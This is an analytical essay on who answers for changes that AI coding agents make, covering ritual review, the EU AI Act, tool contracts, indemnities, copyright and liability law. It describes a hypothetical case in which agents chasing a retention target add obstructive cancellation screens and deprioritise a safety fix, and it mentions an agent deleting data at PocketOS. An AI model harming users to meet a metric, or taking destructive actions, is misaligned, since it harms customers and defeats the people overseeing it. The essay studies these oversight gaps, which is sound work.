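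In the model, an entity has authority over a decision if it has the formal right to set the decision in motion and the organisation recognises it as the decision-maker, whether or not it understands what it is deciding. It has capacity if, in the time available, it can work out what the decision is based on, what it will do and how it could fail, well enough to take responsibility for it. A responsibility vacuum for a decision D then means:

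D occurred, and no entity E has both authority over D and capacity for D.

Whether a reviewer has time to understand what they approve depends on two rates. G is the number of decisions per day that need approval, and H is the number a person can properly verify per day. While G is no larger than H, the reviewer can understand everything they sign. As G rises above H, the time for each decision shrinks. When G reaches some multiple of H, which Romanchuk and Bondar call τ, the reviewer has too little time to understand any of the decisions.

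Suppose the clinic employee has 375 minutes a day for reviewing, and a proper review takes 15 minutes. H is then 375/15, or 25 changes a day. If the agents produce 200 changes a day, G is eight times H, and reviewing every change properly would take eight full-time reviewers. Working alone, the employee would have just under two minutes for each change. If the employee insisted on 15 minutes each, the queue would grow by 175 changes a day. After five working days, 875 changes would be waiting, enough for another 35 days of reviewing.

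If a developer who used to make four or five changes a day increased their output 45-fold, as has happened at Anthropic, they would be responsible for about 200 changes of the same size each day. So even a company with one developer could reach that number, though the clinic company might take longer than Anthropic did.

A company that won't let the queue grow will end up with what Romanchuk and Bondar call ritual review. The reviewer still approves or rejects each change, but no longer needs to understand it to decide. They look at whatever is quick to check, usually whether the automated tests passed. IMD's *The looming AI risk* describes a case outside software, in which the US health insurer Cigna kept people involved only for regulatory compliance once it believed its algorithm could do the job.

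Romanchuk and Bondar argue that adding more automated tests after a bad release can make the vacuum worse. A reviewer short of time will use the quickest evidence available. Every extra test adds a result that they can read in a second, so they spend less time on the code itself. After some months they are also out of practice at reading code, and H falls. More tests would probably not have caught the problem with the clinic's cancellation page, because a typical test would check that each of the four screens loads, not whether there should be four.

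### Testing the model

The paper contains no data. Romanchuk and Bondar write that the vacuum follows from their assumptions and needs no empirical validation. That is logically fair, but a company needs to know whether the assumptions describe it. The five assumptions are that agents can produce more decisions than any fixed number of people can verify, that each decision needs a person's formal approval, that nobody is responsible for whole batches, that the organisation prefers speed to careful checking, and that authority attaches to individual decisions.

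The best evidence on how people review agents' work comes from *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026). The researchers interviewed 17 experienced users of coding agents, 12 of whom worked at the same technology company as they did. These users took shortcuts much like those in the model. They read test results because that was easier than reading the code. They checked the agent's plan and assumed the agent had followed it, or they skimmed its summary for anything odd. One developer had shipped a feature in Go, a programming language he hadn't known a month earlier, and said he had read every line and they "looked legit".

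The developers in these interviews mostly gave agents fairly small tasks, so they were taking shortcuts with far fewer than 200 changes a day to review. This supports the claim that ritual review happens, but weakens the explanation that volume causes it. Some ritual review seems to come from an ordinary tendency to save effort. The Go developer had time to read the code but still wasn't equipped to judge it, so slowing the agents down wouldn't have been enough.

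Dhanorkar and colleagues also found much oversight that the model leaves out. Developers set up their agents in advance to prevent mistakes they had seen before, and worked on plans with them before any code existed. A reviewer who helped write the plan can judge a change much better in two minutes than one who is seeing it for the first time. If the clinic founders had read a plan that included "add steps to cancellation", they would have understood the important part of the change without opening the code. Reviewing the plan only works if the agent follows it, which the developers tended to assume.

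The model's sharp threshold is also doubtful. Romanchuk and Bondar describe verification as suddenly ceasing to work beyond τ, but that happens only if reviewers divide their time equally among changes. The employee could instead review 25 changes properly and approve the other 175 without review. If ten changes a day affected billing or cancellation, reviewing those would take 150 minutes and leave more than half the day for the rest. Picking the right ten is hard, though. A change to the cancellation page is easy to spot, but the default that kept charging the clinic manager may have been in old billing code that no change touched.

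More tests needn't make things worse either. Suppose that good tests take over the search for faults and cut a proper review from 15 minutes to five. H would triple from 25 to 75, though that is still well short of 200. Romanchuk and Bondar's argument holds only if reviewers use the saved time to approve more changes instead of thinking harder about each one. The interviews suggest that many would, but they can't show whether reviewers' understanding declines over the months as tests accumulate. One developer argued that nobody would need to read the code if the tests captured exactly what the designer wanted and people took full responsibility for them. But someone at the clinic company would then have had to think of a test such as "a clinic can cancel in two clicks", and that person could have put the requirement in the original instruction.

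The definition also has a gap, because it covers any "entity" and the clinic agents arguably qualify. They had standing permission to release changes and understood this one better than anybody, so under the definition as written there may have been no vacuum. Romanchuk and Bondar would probably disagree, since they say that giving authority to the system abandons individual responsibility instead of restoring it. The definition works better if E has to be someone who can answer for the decision, which rules out the agents.

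The corrected model fits the clinic case well. The founders, who had authority over the page, never saw it, and the employee who did see it had neither the authority nor the time to judge whether it was fair. Romanchuk and Bondar conclude that a company in this position can slow its agents down, make someone responsible for whole batches of changes, or accept that the system decides and the organisation is liable.

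### The founders set the pace

People's capacity to keep up depends on how much time they have, and the founders control that. They decided how many agents to run and let them release changes without asking, and they could cap releases at 25 a day from tomorrow. The founders might find the idea of a responsibility vacuum convenient, but they can't defend themselves by saying that nobody could have kept up, just as a haulage company can't blame a tight timetable when its drivers can keep to it only by speeding.

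So there can be a responsibility vacuum around a particular change but not around the decision to work at that speed. The founders had the authority and capacity to make that decision, which took only simple arithmetic and no knowledge of code. Beckers's participants blamed drivers for choosing to use an automated car. That was harsh because drivers can't make themselves more attentive by trying, whereas founders can make fewer changes.

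The founders might answer, perhaps rightly, that a rival releasing 200 changes a day would take their customers. That would make their pace understandable, but part of the risk would fall on the clinics, which would get little of the benefit from a faster cancellation page. The founders may also lose less by slowing down than they fear. Limiting all releases to 25 a day would give up seven-eighths of the agents' output, whereas limiting changes to what customers pay and how they leave would affect only a few releases a day.

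Lack of time is a better excuse for founders when the pace of changes increased gradually. A company could go from 20 changes a day to 200 over a few months as its agents improve, without anyone choosing the higher number. The founders might reasonably take a few weeks to notice that reviewing had become a formality, but after that they are choosing to continue at that pace.

The employee has a much stronger excuse, because they didn't set the pace and might risk their job by holding up releases. But they still have a duty to warn the founders. An approval implies that somebody has looked at the change, so a reviewer who signs 200 changes a day and says nothing lets the founders rely on a check that isn't happening. Once the employee has warned them, the founders bear most of the blame for carrying on.

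### What European law requires of human overseers

The European Union's AI Act is one of the few laws that address the overseer's position directly. Article 14, which applies mainly to providers, requires them to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, overseers must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, notice when it is behaving oddly, interpret its output correctly, and stay aware of their tendency to rely on it too much. They must also be able to ignore or reverse its output, and to stop it.

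Article 26(2) requires the deployer, the organisation that uses the system, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the necessary support. This comes close to the management principle of matching responsibility with authority. Together the two articles cover the power to refuse, the knowledge to judge and, to some extent, access to the reasons, but neither sets a minimum time per decision. A regulator could argue that an overseer with two minutes per change lacks "necessary support" or can't oversee effectively, but a company might well argue that training and a stop button are enough.

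These duties don't apply yet. They were due in August 2026, but the EU postponed them through the Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending regulation that took effect on 27 July 2026, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules*. Stand-alone high-risk systems now have until 2 December 2027, and those built into products already covered by EU safety law have until 2 August 2028, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a research service briefing updated in October 2026, therefore gives 2028 as the expected date for the Act to take full effect.

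Most product work will remain outside these duties even then, because "high-risk" depends on what a system is for, not on how independently it acts. The stand-alone category covers a list of sensitive uses, including employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure (National Law Review), as well as biometrics, migration and access to essential services (Cuatrecasas). The loan systems in Lee's interviews would probably count if European banks used them to assess individual customers. An agent that reorders a software backlog and redesigns a cancellation page would not.

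A single agent can do both kinds of work. Mona, the agent that runs the café in Stockholm, advertised for staff. If it also screened the applicants, the employment rules would probably cover the screening but not its tomato orders. The clinic founders could also come under the Act if their software began to rank emergency patients by urgency, because the list includes emergency triage. But Article 14 aims to protect health, safety and fundamental rights, and it would be hard to argue that two months of subscription charges threatened any of those. The founders' obligations to check their agents' work on the page that trapped the clinic manager are more likely to come from contracts, including the terms they accepted when they rented the tool.

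## What tool contracts and repository records say about who answers for code

When an agent changes a product's code, the contract for the tool divides responsibility between its provider and the customer. The repository, the shared store that holds the code and its history, controls who can change what and records what they did. Farrag and Saber compared the two for four coding tools and found little connection between them. The contracts treat everything an agent produces as one class, whereas a repository handles one change at a time.

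### How the cancellation page would reach the clinics

Suppose the clinic company had used GitHub's Copilot cloud agent, and one of the founders had assigned it the retention task. The table lists nine events in the history of the cancellation page, based on Farrag and Saber's reading of GitHub's documentation. A commit is a saved change to the code.

| Event | Who may act | Who acted | Check before it goes ahead | Record |
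|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assigning the task | Anyone with permission to change the code | The founder | None | The assignment |
| Planning | The agent | The agent | None, though people can read the plan | The plan, visible in the session |
| Writing the code | The agent | The agent, with the founder as co-author | None | A signed commit with a link to the session log |
| Opening the pull request | The agent | The agent | None | The pull request |
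| Running automated tests | Anyone with permission to change the code | The employee, who clicks to let them run | The click, unless the company has turned it off | The test run itself |
| Review | The employee or a founder | The employee | None, though GitHub advises a thorough look | A comment, if the employee submits one |
| Approval | Anyone except the agent and the founder who assigned the task | The employee | Approval is compulsory only if the company has made it so | A submitted review |
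| Merging | A person | The employee | The agent can't merge its own pull request | The merge |
| Release | Reviewers the company names | The employee | Only if the company has set one up | An approval of the release |

GitHub's terms make the user responsible for the output, so the same party, which would normally be the company, bears the consequences at all nine events. The terms therefore don't distinguish between the founder who assigned the task and the employee who approved the page.

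In the repository, Copilot's commits list the agent as author and the person who assigned the task as co-author, so anyone investigating the clinic manager's complaint would find the founder's name as well as the employee's. GitHub also stops the person who asked for a change from approving it. That rule matters in a three-person company because, if the employee had assigned the task, a founder would have had to approve the page, though possibly without reading it.

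Other tools record different names. Devin's commits carry the name of a bot. Claude Code posts its replies to reviewers under the user's account, with a label identifying them as written by the agent. It also adds a line naming the model to each commit, but the user can turn that off.

Most of the checks are optional too. Farrag and Saber examined 18 mechanisms across the four tools and found 15 that can hold up a change until someone or something has checked it. A company can leave 13 of those off, turn them off or let certain people bypass them. For nine of the 15, no vendor states whether the check is on by default, so a founder can't tell from the documentation what protection the company starts with. Even a compulsory check may amount to ritual review. GitHub won't run certain tests on an agent's code until an employee clicks a button, but the employee can click it without reading the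 code.

### What an approval proves

Farrag and Saber archived 121 documents, including 18 policy documents from seven providers and the documentation for Copilot, Devin, Cursor and Claude Code. Most of the providers' terms require the user to check what the agent produces. Farrag and Saber found no record, in any of the 36 combinations of tool and event, that would show the user had done so. The records show that somebody approved or merged a change, but not that anybody examined it.

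GitHub's audit log records that someone submitted a review, but not whether the review was an approval or just a comment, and it keeps the entry for 180 days. The pull request's own page does show approvals, and it normally lasts as long as the repository. Farrag and Saber therefore go too far when they conclude that, seven months after a merge, the published record couldn't show who had endorsed the change. But their main point holds, because the pull request page doesn't show what the approver read or understood either.

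Approvals were weak evidence of careful review long before agents wrote code. Farrag and Saber cite Bacchelli and Bird's study of 570 review comments at Microsoft, which found that only 14% concerned defects. They also cite Peralta and colleagues, who inspected 717 pull requests written by agents. Of those that people merged, 15.4% showed explicit involvement by a reviewer and 5.5% showed no visible interaction at all. A reviewer can read a change carefully and leave no trace, so these figures show what was recorded more reliably than what reviewers did.

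It is hard to prove that a record doesn't exist. When Farrag and Saber checked their own eight claims that the documentation lacked something, later readings refuted five, and one of the remaining three needed a substantial qualification. For example, the first reading found nothing in Claude Code's documentation that would stop an agent from merging unapproved work, but a second reader found a page describing an "auto mode" in which a classifier, a model that sorts actions into allowed and blocked, blocks such merges by default. The finding that nothing records the user's check is also a claim that something is missing. It is probably right, because a second person re-read the tool makers' pages and didn't overturn it, but one overlooked page could still change it.

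The classification of the mechanisms is more reliable, though the sample is small. A second coder, who hadn't seen the first coder's answers, decided whether each mechanism forces a check and whether a person performs it. The two coders agreed on 23 of 25 decisions. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance and equals 1 when agreement is perfect, was 0.81 for the first question and 0.75 for the second. With only 13 and 12 decisions, the true values could be as low as 0.44 and 0.28. Both disagreements concerned the rule that Copilot can't approve its own work. The second coder was right that the rule wasn't in the archive, because the address of the archived page had returned an error.

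### What users agree to

The founders would have found much the same terms with almost any tool. *Accountable Agents in Software Engineering* (Treude, 2026) compared fourteen policy documents for nine coding tools. Providers generally transfer any rights they hold in the output to users and make users responsible for whether it is correct and legal. OpenAI assigns the output to users and requires them to evaluate its accuracy, with human review where appropriate. GitHub's Copilot terms require users to make sure that its suggestions don't break the law or infringe anyone's rights.

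The providers differ more in what happens when someone sues. Replit and Cursor require users to indemnify them, which means covering the provider's losses from certain claims. JetBrains requires this for claims about users' inputs and outputs. Anthropic's consumer terms limit its total liability to the amount the user paid or $100, whichever is greater.

Treude objects that these terms treat delegating work to an agent like using a tool. When the software only suggested the next few lines, a developer who accepted them had usually just read them. An agent may plan, write and test a change before anybody looks at it, but the user's duty under the terms is the same. The comparison of terms mixes consumer and business contracts, so it is better evidence of the general pattern than of the founders' position. The founders would probably buy under business terms, which tend to protect customers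 somewhat more.

Farrag and Saber searched all 18 policy documents for words naming the nine events and found none used in that sense. "Assignment" meant transferring a contract, and "approval" meant things like agreeing to a settlement. Even the parts of GitHub's terms that cover AI describe output that a feature generates and never mention an agent that acts. The closest match is an older GitHub rule about machine accounts, which people set up to run automated tasks. Several users may direct such an account, but its owner is "ultimately responsible for the machine's actions."

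Farrag and Saber also found that GitHub requires individual users to review, test and validate output, but its documents for large business customers contain no such requirement. Those customers probably run the most agents. The difference may matter less than it seems, because they may still have a duty to check output under general law or under documents that Farrag and Saber didn't collect.

Providers have begun to address agents more directly. Under the section on agentic features in OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), updated in November, users decide what access, authority and instructions to give an agent and are responsible for what it does on their behalf. They must also provide oversight that suits the task and its possible consequences, including clear instructions, appropriate limits and a review of the agent's actions.

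If those terms had applied to the clinic agents, the founders would have struggled to show that they had complied. "Raise retention by 5%" is hardly a clear instruction, and a $500 limit doesn't protect clinics. The clause is reasonable as advice, and it improves on a general duty to evaluate "output". But it makes the customer responsible for all the oversight, without any promise that a person can keep up with the agent. It also leaves the company to decide who does that oversight.

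### When the tool does the checking

Cursor's terms of August 2026, which Farrag and Saber quote, make users responsible for evaluating the agent's suggestions and for all the risks of using them. But Cursor's PR Routing & Approval product lets its agent approve changes by itself below a set level of risk. Users can therefore leave the evaluation that the terms require of them to Cursor's own software.

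People can delegate a job and remain responsible for it, so this isn't necessarily a contradiction. Cursor's documentation also warns that the product doesn't replace a full code review, and the product withholds approval when an AI reviewer finds something that needs a person's attention. For Farrag and Saber, the difficulty is that the approval record doesn't distinguish a person's judgement of the change from the software's. The approval alone therefore doesn't establish whether the user evaluated the change.

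The cancellation page might well have passed such a check. It caused no crashes, cost little and affected a small part of the product. Unless the founders had set the software to treat changes to cancellation as risky, it could have approved the page without anyone at the company seeing it. The founders would have contributed only the threshold for approval, which they might have chosen months before anyone thought of the page.

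On September 1, 2026, GitHub introduced a similar option that lets administrators authorise Copilot's code review to approve changes. The option is off by default, and Cursor's product is probably off until a customer sets it up. So a company still has to choose this arrangement, and whoever makes that choice is a better candidate to answer for the approvals than an employee who never saw them.

Under a separate provision of Cursor's terms, a user who enables automatic code execution takes on all the risks, explicitly including data loss, and must make sure that safeguards, testing and monitoring are in place. These terms are dated four months after the April deletion at PocketOS. If the same wording applied then, and PocketOS had turned on automatic execution, Cursor would have had a strong contractual defence. That would affect whether PocketOS could recover money from Cursor, but it wouldn't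 show that Cursor had designed its guardrails well.

### What providers take on

Providers do accept some risk, mainly that someone will sue the customer because the agent's output copied their work. Providers cover this with an indemnity of their own, a promise to defend the customer and pay any award or approved settlement. The table compares Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* with OpenAI's service terms and the May 2025 version of OpenAI's agreement with business customers.

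| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Claims it covers | Paid use of the service, or its output, infringes someone's intellectual property | The service or its output infringes someone's intellectual property |
| Output that the customer edits or combines with other software | Not covered to the extent that the claim arises from the edit or combination | Not covered |
| Other exclusions | Include patented inventions that the output puts into practice, and uses the customer should have known were infringing | Include beta services, safety or citation features the customer ignored, and output the customer should have known was infringing |
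| Limit on the indemnity | None | None |
| Limit on most other claims | The previous 12 months' fees | The previous 12 months' payments |
| What the customer must cover in return | Claims about its inputs, or about use that breaks certain rules | Claims about its applications or content, or about use that breaks the agreement |

The exclusion for edited or combined output matters a great deal for code, because developers often edit what an agent writes and almost always combine it with other people's code. Suppose an agent copies forty lines from someone else's program, and the employee then changes the colour of a button. Anthropic's indemnity should still apply to the forty lines, because a claim over them wouldn't arise from the employee's change. OpenAI's exclusion has no such qualification, so if read literally it would leave very little of a real product covered. An arbitrator might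 read it more narrowly, but the founders would be unwise to rely on that.

A customer may also have to prove that it used the right settings. Under Microsoft's *Customer Copyright Commitment Required Mitigations*, customers of services such as Azure OpenAI who ask for a defence must show that they met all the relevant requirements. Under an older version of Microsoft's *GitHub Offerings*, Copilot users got no defence unless they had set Copilot's filter for duplicated code to "Block". A company that turned the filter off, even briefly, or can't show that it was on, could lose that protection.

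None of these indemnities would help the founders with the clinic manager. She isn't complaining about copied code, and the indemnities don't cover harm caused by what the code does. To recover for that harm, the founders would need an ordinary claim against a provider. But Anthropic supplies its service and outputs "as is", with no warranty that they are accurate or fit for a particular purpose, and OpenAI promises only that its services will work broadly as its documentation describes. The cancellation page worked as the agents intended, so it is hard to see what promise either company would have broken.

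Even a successful claim might recover little. If the founders paid $300 a month for a service under terms like these, they could usually recover at most $3,600, even if the page had led to $50,000 in refunds and legal costs. Anthropic's terms also exclude lost revenue and lost data, which are the main losses in an accident like the one at PocketOS. A low cap has some justification, since a provider that charges $300 a month can't sensibly insure every business built on its model. But it leaves most of the loss with the customer, even when the provider was better placed to prevent it.

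The founders may not have a contract with the company that trained the model, because they rent their agents from a separate tool provider. In that case, the model provider's indemnity primarily protects the tool provider, and the founders get only what the tool provider promises them. The clinic manager has accepted none of these terms, so they don't limit what she can claim from anyone.

### Whether anyone owns the code

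Ownership in the terms means property rights, and the providers don't guarantee that any exist. Anthropic assigns the customer its rights in the output "(if any)", and OpenAI includes the same qualification. A provider can't transfer a copyright that doesn't exist, and much agent-written code may have no copyright under American law.

The leading case is *Thaler v. Perlmutter*. Stephen Thaler, a computer scientist, tried to register the copyright in a picture and named his AI system as its only author. The US Copyright Office refused, and in March 2025 the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., agreed that copyright requires a human author. The court didn't rule out protection for work that people make with AI's help. It didn't decide how much a person has to contribute, because Thaler had said the machine was the sole author.

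The Copyright Office addressed that question in a January 2025 report on copyrightability. It concluded that prompts alone don't give a person enough control over the output of current systems to make that person its author, even if they spend a long time refining the prompts. A person can hold copyright in the parts they wrote, their creative changes to the output, and their creative selection or arrangement of the material. Courts don't have to follow the Office, and they have had few chances to apply these ideas to code.

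In the Office's view, nobody would own the copyright in the cancellation page, because the founder supplied a goal and the employee looked for faults without writing anything. If the employee had rewritten two of the four screens in an original way, the company would probably own the copyright in those two, because American law normally treats an employer as the author of what its staff write at work. That rule doesn't cover an agent's work, which has no human author. Someone who designed the product's overall structure and chose how its parts fit together might have a claim to that arrangement, even if agents wrote each part.

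The practical loss is smaller than "nobody owns the code" suggests. Copyright protects how a program is written, not what it does, so a rival could always have built its own four screens. The scheduling company also runs most of its code on its own servers, where rivals can't see it. Trade-secret law can protect valuable code that a company keeps secret, and it doesn't require a human author. The page's code is more exposed because it runs in the customer's browser, where anyone can look at it.

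The uncertainty matters most when the founders raise money or sell the company. Investors and buyers usually ask for a warranty, a formal promise that the company owns the intellectual property in its product and doesn't infringe anyone else's. If the promise is false, the founders or the company may have to pay. The promise was fairly safe when employees wrote all the code and had signed their rights over to the company, but when agents write most of it, a founder who signs the old wording may be promising that the company owns a copyright it doesn't have.

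A founder can more safely promise that staff and contractors have assigned their rights to the company, that the provider's terms give the company whatever rights exist in the output, and that the founder knows of nobody else who claims the code. Promising that the code is unique is harder, because OpenAI warns that other users may receive similar output. OpenAI also warns that code from its tools may be subject to other people's licences, including open-source ones, so a founder can't assume the code is free of them. A buyer who wants more assurance can ask for a scan of the code against public software. A record of what people wrote or rewrote would support a claim to those parts.

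The founders should also keep a copy of the terms that applied when the agents wrote the code. GitHub lists different contracts for different products, and one set of Copilot terms covers only direct licence purchases made before March 5, 2026. Farrag and Saber found a current GitHub document that still referred business customers to those superseded terms. A founder who relies on today's website to answer a buyer's questions could easily describe the wrong contract.

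The bargain Treude describes is therefore less even than it looks. The customer receives whatever property rights exist in the output, which may be none, and becomes responsible for checking all of it. The company would have to answer for the cancellation page even if nobody owned any of its code.

### The Linux kernel's rule

Open-source projects have to settle who answers for code without a customer contract, because they accept contributions from people they may never have met. Under GitHub's terms, anyone who adds material to a repository with a licence automatically agrees that they have the right to offer it on the same terms. A contributor can therefore make this promise about code an agent wrote without realising it.

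Contributors to the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, add a "Signed-off-by" line to each change to certify that they have the right to submit it under the project's licence. The kernel's documentation on AI coding assistants forbids agents from adding that line because only a human can legally make the certification. The person who submits the change must review all the AI-generated code, check that it complies with the licence and take full responsibility for it. A separate "Assisted-by" line names the model and tools used.

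This rule is much more specific than the providers' terms because it ties responsibility to a particular change and a named person, and the line stays in the project's history with the code. The submitter also answers to the kernel's maintainers, who can question a change and refuse it. That comes close to accountability in Bovens's sense, which a clause in a tool provider's contract doesn't supply.

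A signature still doesn't prove that the signer read the code. Signers may also have to certify something they can't know, because an agent can reproduce licensed code without telling them where it came from. And if the code has no copyright, the project may be unable to enforce its licence on it, since open-source licences rely mainly on copyright.

The rule is fairer to a kernel contributor than it would be to the clinic employee. A contributor who doesn't understand an agent's change can choose not to submit it, and nobody at Linux requires them to submit 200 changes a day. If the founders required the employee to sign for every change at the agents' pace, every record would name a person, but that person would have no more time to read the changes.

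## When the law treats an agent's act as the company's own

If the clinic manager sued the company, the employee's name on the approval would hardly matter. A company can act only through others, and courts have long had rules for deciding when it is responsible for what they did. Most of these rules assume that a person acted. Nobody has yet written a full set of rules for AI agents, so a claimant has to argue that one of the existing rules covers what the agent did.

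| Route | What the claimant has to show | Example | Usual defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contract | The company used the software to make or carry out the deal, and broke it | *Quoine v B2C2* (Singapore, 2020) | The other side knew the software had made a mistake |
| Representation | The company carelessly gave false information, and the customer reasonably relied on it | *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (Canada, 2024) | The customer should have checked |
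| Negligence | The company took too little care and so caused a foreseeable kind of harm | *Hughes v Lord Advocate* (UK, 1963) | Nobody could have expected this |
| Employer's liability, if courts extended it to software | The worker wronged someone in the course of the job | *Bushey v. United States* (US, 1968) | The worker was pursuing private business |
| Consumer protection, which a regulator enforces | The company deceived customers or treated them unfairly | *FTC v. Amazon* (US, settled 2025) | Customers could easily have avoided the loss |

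### Promises and statements made by software

The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a 1999 model law that every US state except New York has adopted, covers "electronic agents", meaning programs that act without a person reviewing each step. Two such programs can form a contract even if no individual knew what the programs were doing or what the terms were. The federal E-SIGN Act of 2000 has a similar rule, provided the program's action is "legally attributable" to the person to be bound. Both laws treat the program as a tool rather than a person, and the results bind whoever uses it.

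So if the clinic agents had e-mailed forty clinics an offer of 20% off, the company would almost certainly have owed them the discount, even though neither founder had seen it. The founders would have a defence if the clinics knew the price was a mistake, for example because an agent had offered a $100 subscription for ten cents.

That defence depends on what somebody knew, which makes it hard to apply when both sides use software. In *Quoine v B2C2*, B2C2's trading program sold cryptocurrency at about 250 times the market price after a fault on Quoine's exchange, and Quoine reversed the trades. Singapore's Court of Appeal looked at what B2C2's programmer knew when he wrote the program. He hadn't been trying to exploit anyone's mistake, so most of the judges held that Quoine had broken its contract. These judges relied on the program being deterministic, meaning that the same inputs always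 produce the same output. The programmer had therefore in effect chosen the price in advance, whereas nobody at the clinic company chose anything so specific.

*Moffatt v. Air Canada* concerned a false statement rather than a contract. In 2022, Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had died, asked the airline's chatbot about bereavement fares. The chatbot replied that Moffatt could buy a ticket at the normal price and claim the reduction within 90 days. The airline's policy, on a page the chatbot linked to, ruled out claims after travel. British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims, found negligent misrepresentation. Air Canada owed Moffatt a duty of care and hadn't taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and Moffatt had lost money by reasonably relying on its answer. The tribunal saw no reason why a customer should have to check one part of a website against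 another. It awarded about C$650 in damages, plus interest and fees.

In *AI and Liability*, Schneier (2026) writes that Air Canada called its chatbot a "separate legal entity", but those were the tribunal's words for what the airline's position amounted to. Air Canada had argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The case is therefore weaker evidence than it seems that companies will try to pass software off as a separate person. The decision also doesn't bind other courts, and the chatbot only gave information, whereas the clinic agents changed the product.

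A German court ruled similarly in June 2026, holding Google liable for the AI summaries above its search results. According to Schneier, the court rejected the argument that users can check the summaries themselves and know not to trust AI blindly. It called the summaries "above all an expression of Google's business activities". Schneier welcomes the ruling because he thinks a company that would be liable for a human writer's errors should still be liable if it replaces the writer with AI. He estimates that Google produces 16,000 wrong summaries a second. That figure is too high because it assumes every search produces a summary, but even a small fraction of it would mean many possible claims. The ruling may be overturned on appeal.

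The clinic manager would have a claim like Moffatt's if she had read on the third screen that her cancellation was complete. If the screen showed only another question, it contained no false statement, and she would do better to rely on the contract. She usually wouldn't have to show that anyone was careless to prove a breach of contract. If the contract let clinics leave at any time, she could argue that the company broke it by obstructing her, since American contracts generally carry a duty of good faith. The founders might reply that their terms made cancellation final only after the confirmation e-mail. The result would depend on the wording of those terms, and very little on whether agents or people had built the page.

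### Negligence when the agent's choice was a surprise

Negligence matters more to people who have no contract with the company. Suppose the agents ranked the fix for double bookings below the cancellation page. A patient with chest pain then arrives at a clinic, finds that someone else has the same appointment, goes home and has a heart attack. The patient would have to prove that the company owed patients a duty of care and breached it, that the breach caused the injury, and that an injury of that kind was foreseeable.

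The duty is open to dispute. A company that sells scheduling software to clinics can expect patients to depend on the software, though the founders might say that deciding what to do with a patient in pain is the clinic's job.

To decide whether there was a breach, a court would compare the founders with a reasonable company in their position. Following common practice isn't always enough. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), an American appeals court held tug owners liable for barges lost in a storm because their tugs had no working radios to receive the forecast, even though most tugs then had none either. According to PYMNTS's *Who Is Legally Responsible When an AI Agent Causes Harm?* (2026), the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit gives a similar warning about AI agents, that what passes for reasonable care today may look negligent once industry standards become firmer.

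The standard might also cover how a company reviews its agents' work. Artzt and deVadoss argue in *Agentic AI Is acting, but the law still assumes humans* that legal duties should follow from the decision to let an agent act without prior review. They consider oversight meaningful only if the person has the information, authority and time to stop an action before it does harm. A court that agreed would give the employee's two-minute check very little weight as evidence of care.

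A court has little reason to treat the agents' ranking as an outside event that breaks the chain of causation between the founders' instruction and the injury. A stranger's deliberate act can sometimes break that chain, and the founders might argue that the agents' choice did too. But the founders had put the agents there to make this sort of choice.

The remaining question is foreseeability, where an agent's unexpected choice helps the company most. In *Hughes v Lord Advocate*, workers left a manhole open in an Edinburgh street, covered by a tent and surrounded by paraffin lamps. An eight-year-old boy knocked a lamp into the hole, and the explosion burned him badly. The House of Lords held the workers' employer liable even though nobody could have predicted the explosion, because burns were a foreseeable result of leaving paraffin lamps within children's reach.

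It is hard to decide how broadly to describe a harm when asking whether it was foreseeable. "The agents might do something harmful" covers every harm, while "the agents will rank ticket 31 below ticket 12" is too specific for anyone to have foreseen. American courts often handle this by asking which risks made the conduct careless. Giving the agents a retention target with no other priorities was careless because they might neglect whatever didn't help to meet it quickly, and a missed appointment falls within that risk. If the agents had instead broken into a rival's computers to copy its customer list, the rival would have a harder case than the patient, unless the founders had also been careless about what the agents could access.

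A negligence claim would be of little help to the manager herself, because she lost only money and many American courts don't allow such claims for purely financial losses between parties to a contract.

### What California's statute removes

In California, a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" AI that allegedly harmed the claimant may not assert as a defence that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". This rule is section 1714.46 of the Civil Code (FindLaw, *California Code, Civil Code*), which was enacted by AB 316 and has been in force since January 2026. The defendant may still raise any other affirmative defence, "including evidence relevant to causation or foreseeability", and present other evidence about the comparative fault of "any other person or entity".

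PYMNTS summarises this as a ban on arguing that the AI itself caused the harm, but the founders would still have a good deal to say in their defence.

| What the founders might argue | Does the section allow it? |
|---|---|
| The agents decided this by themselves, so the company isn't liable | No |
| The manager would have been charged anyway, because she gave up before reaching the new screens | Yes, as evidence on causation |
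| No careful company would have expected agents to do this | Yes, as evidence on foreseeability |
| The tool provider should have made its agents ask before changing anything to do with billing | Yes, as comparative fault |
| The agents themselves were 40% at fault | Probably not, because an agent is neither a person nor a legal entity |

A company can use almost the same facts to argue that the agent acted autonomously or that nobody could have foreseen what it did. In arguing autonomy, the company assumes that the agent's independence settles the question, whereas it has to bring evidence that the act was unforeseeable. The claimant can answer that evidence with earlier incidents, the provider's warnings or the founders' own logs. The foreseeability argument will get harder to win as reports of misbehaving agents accumulate.

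Comparative fault affects who pays in the end. Suppose the patient's medical bills and lost earnings come to $100,000, and a jury puts 60% of the fault on the founders' company, 30% on the tool provider and 10% on the clinic. California makes defendants jointly liable for economic losses, so the patient could collect the whole sum from the founders' company. The company could then try to recover $30,000 from the tool provider, but if its contract capped the provider's liability at $3,600, it might have to bear most of that $30,000 itself.

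The section creates no new duty, and a claimant still has to prove everything else. The Office of Assemblywoman Maggy Krell's *Governor signs bill that will help ensure accountability for AI harm* quotes Krell, who wrote the bill, calling it "a simple but powerful guardrail". The bill is simple, but how powerful it is depends on how many defendants would have won with the argument it forbids. Air Canada's experience suggests that few would have. The section probably helps claimants more by saving them the cost of contesting that argument.

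### Why software isn't a legal agent

In the much older legal sense of the word, an agent is someone who agrees to act on another's behalf and under their control. The other person, called the principal, is bound by what the agent does with the principal's authority. The Restatement (Third) of Agency, an influential summary of American law from 2006, requires an agent to be a person, which can include a company. It classes computer programs as instruments of whoever uses them. A program can't agree to anything, and it can't owe its principal loyalty or pay damages for disloyalty.

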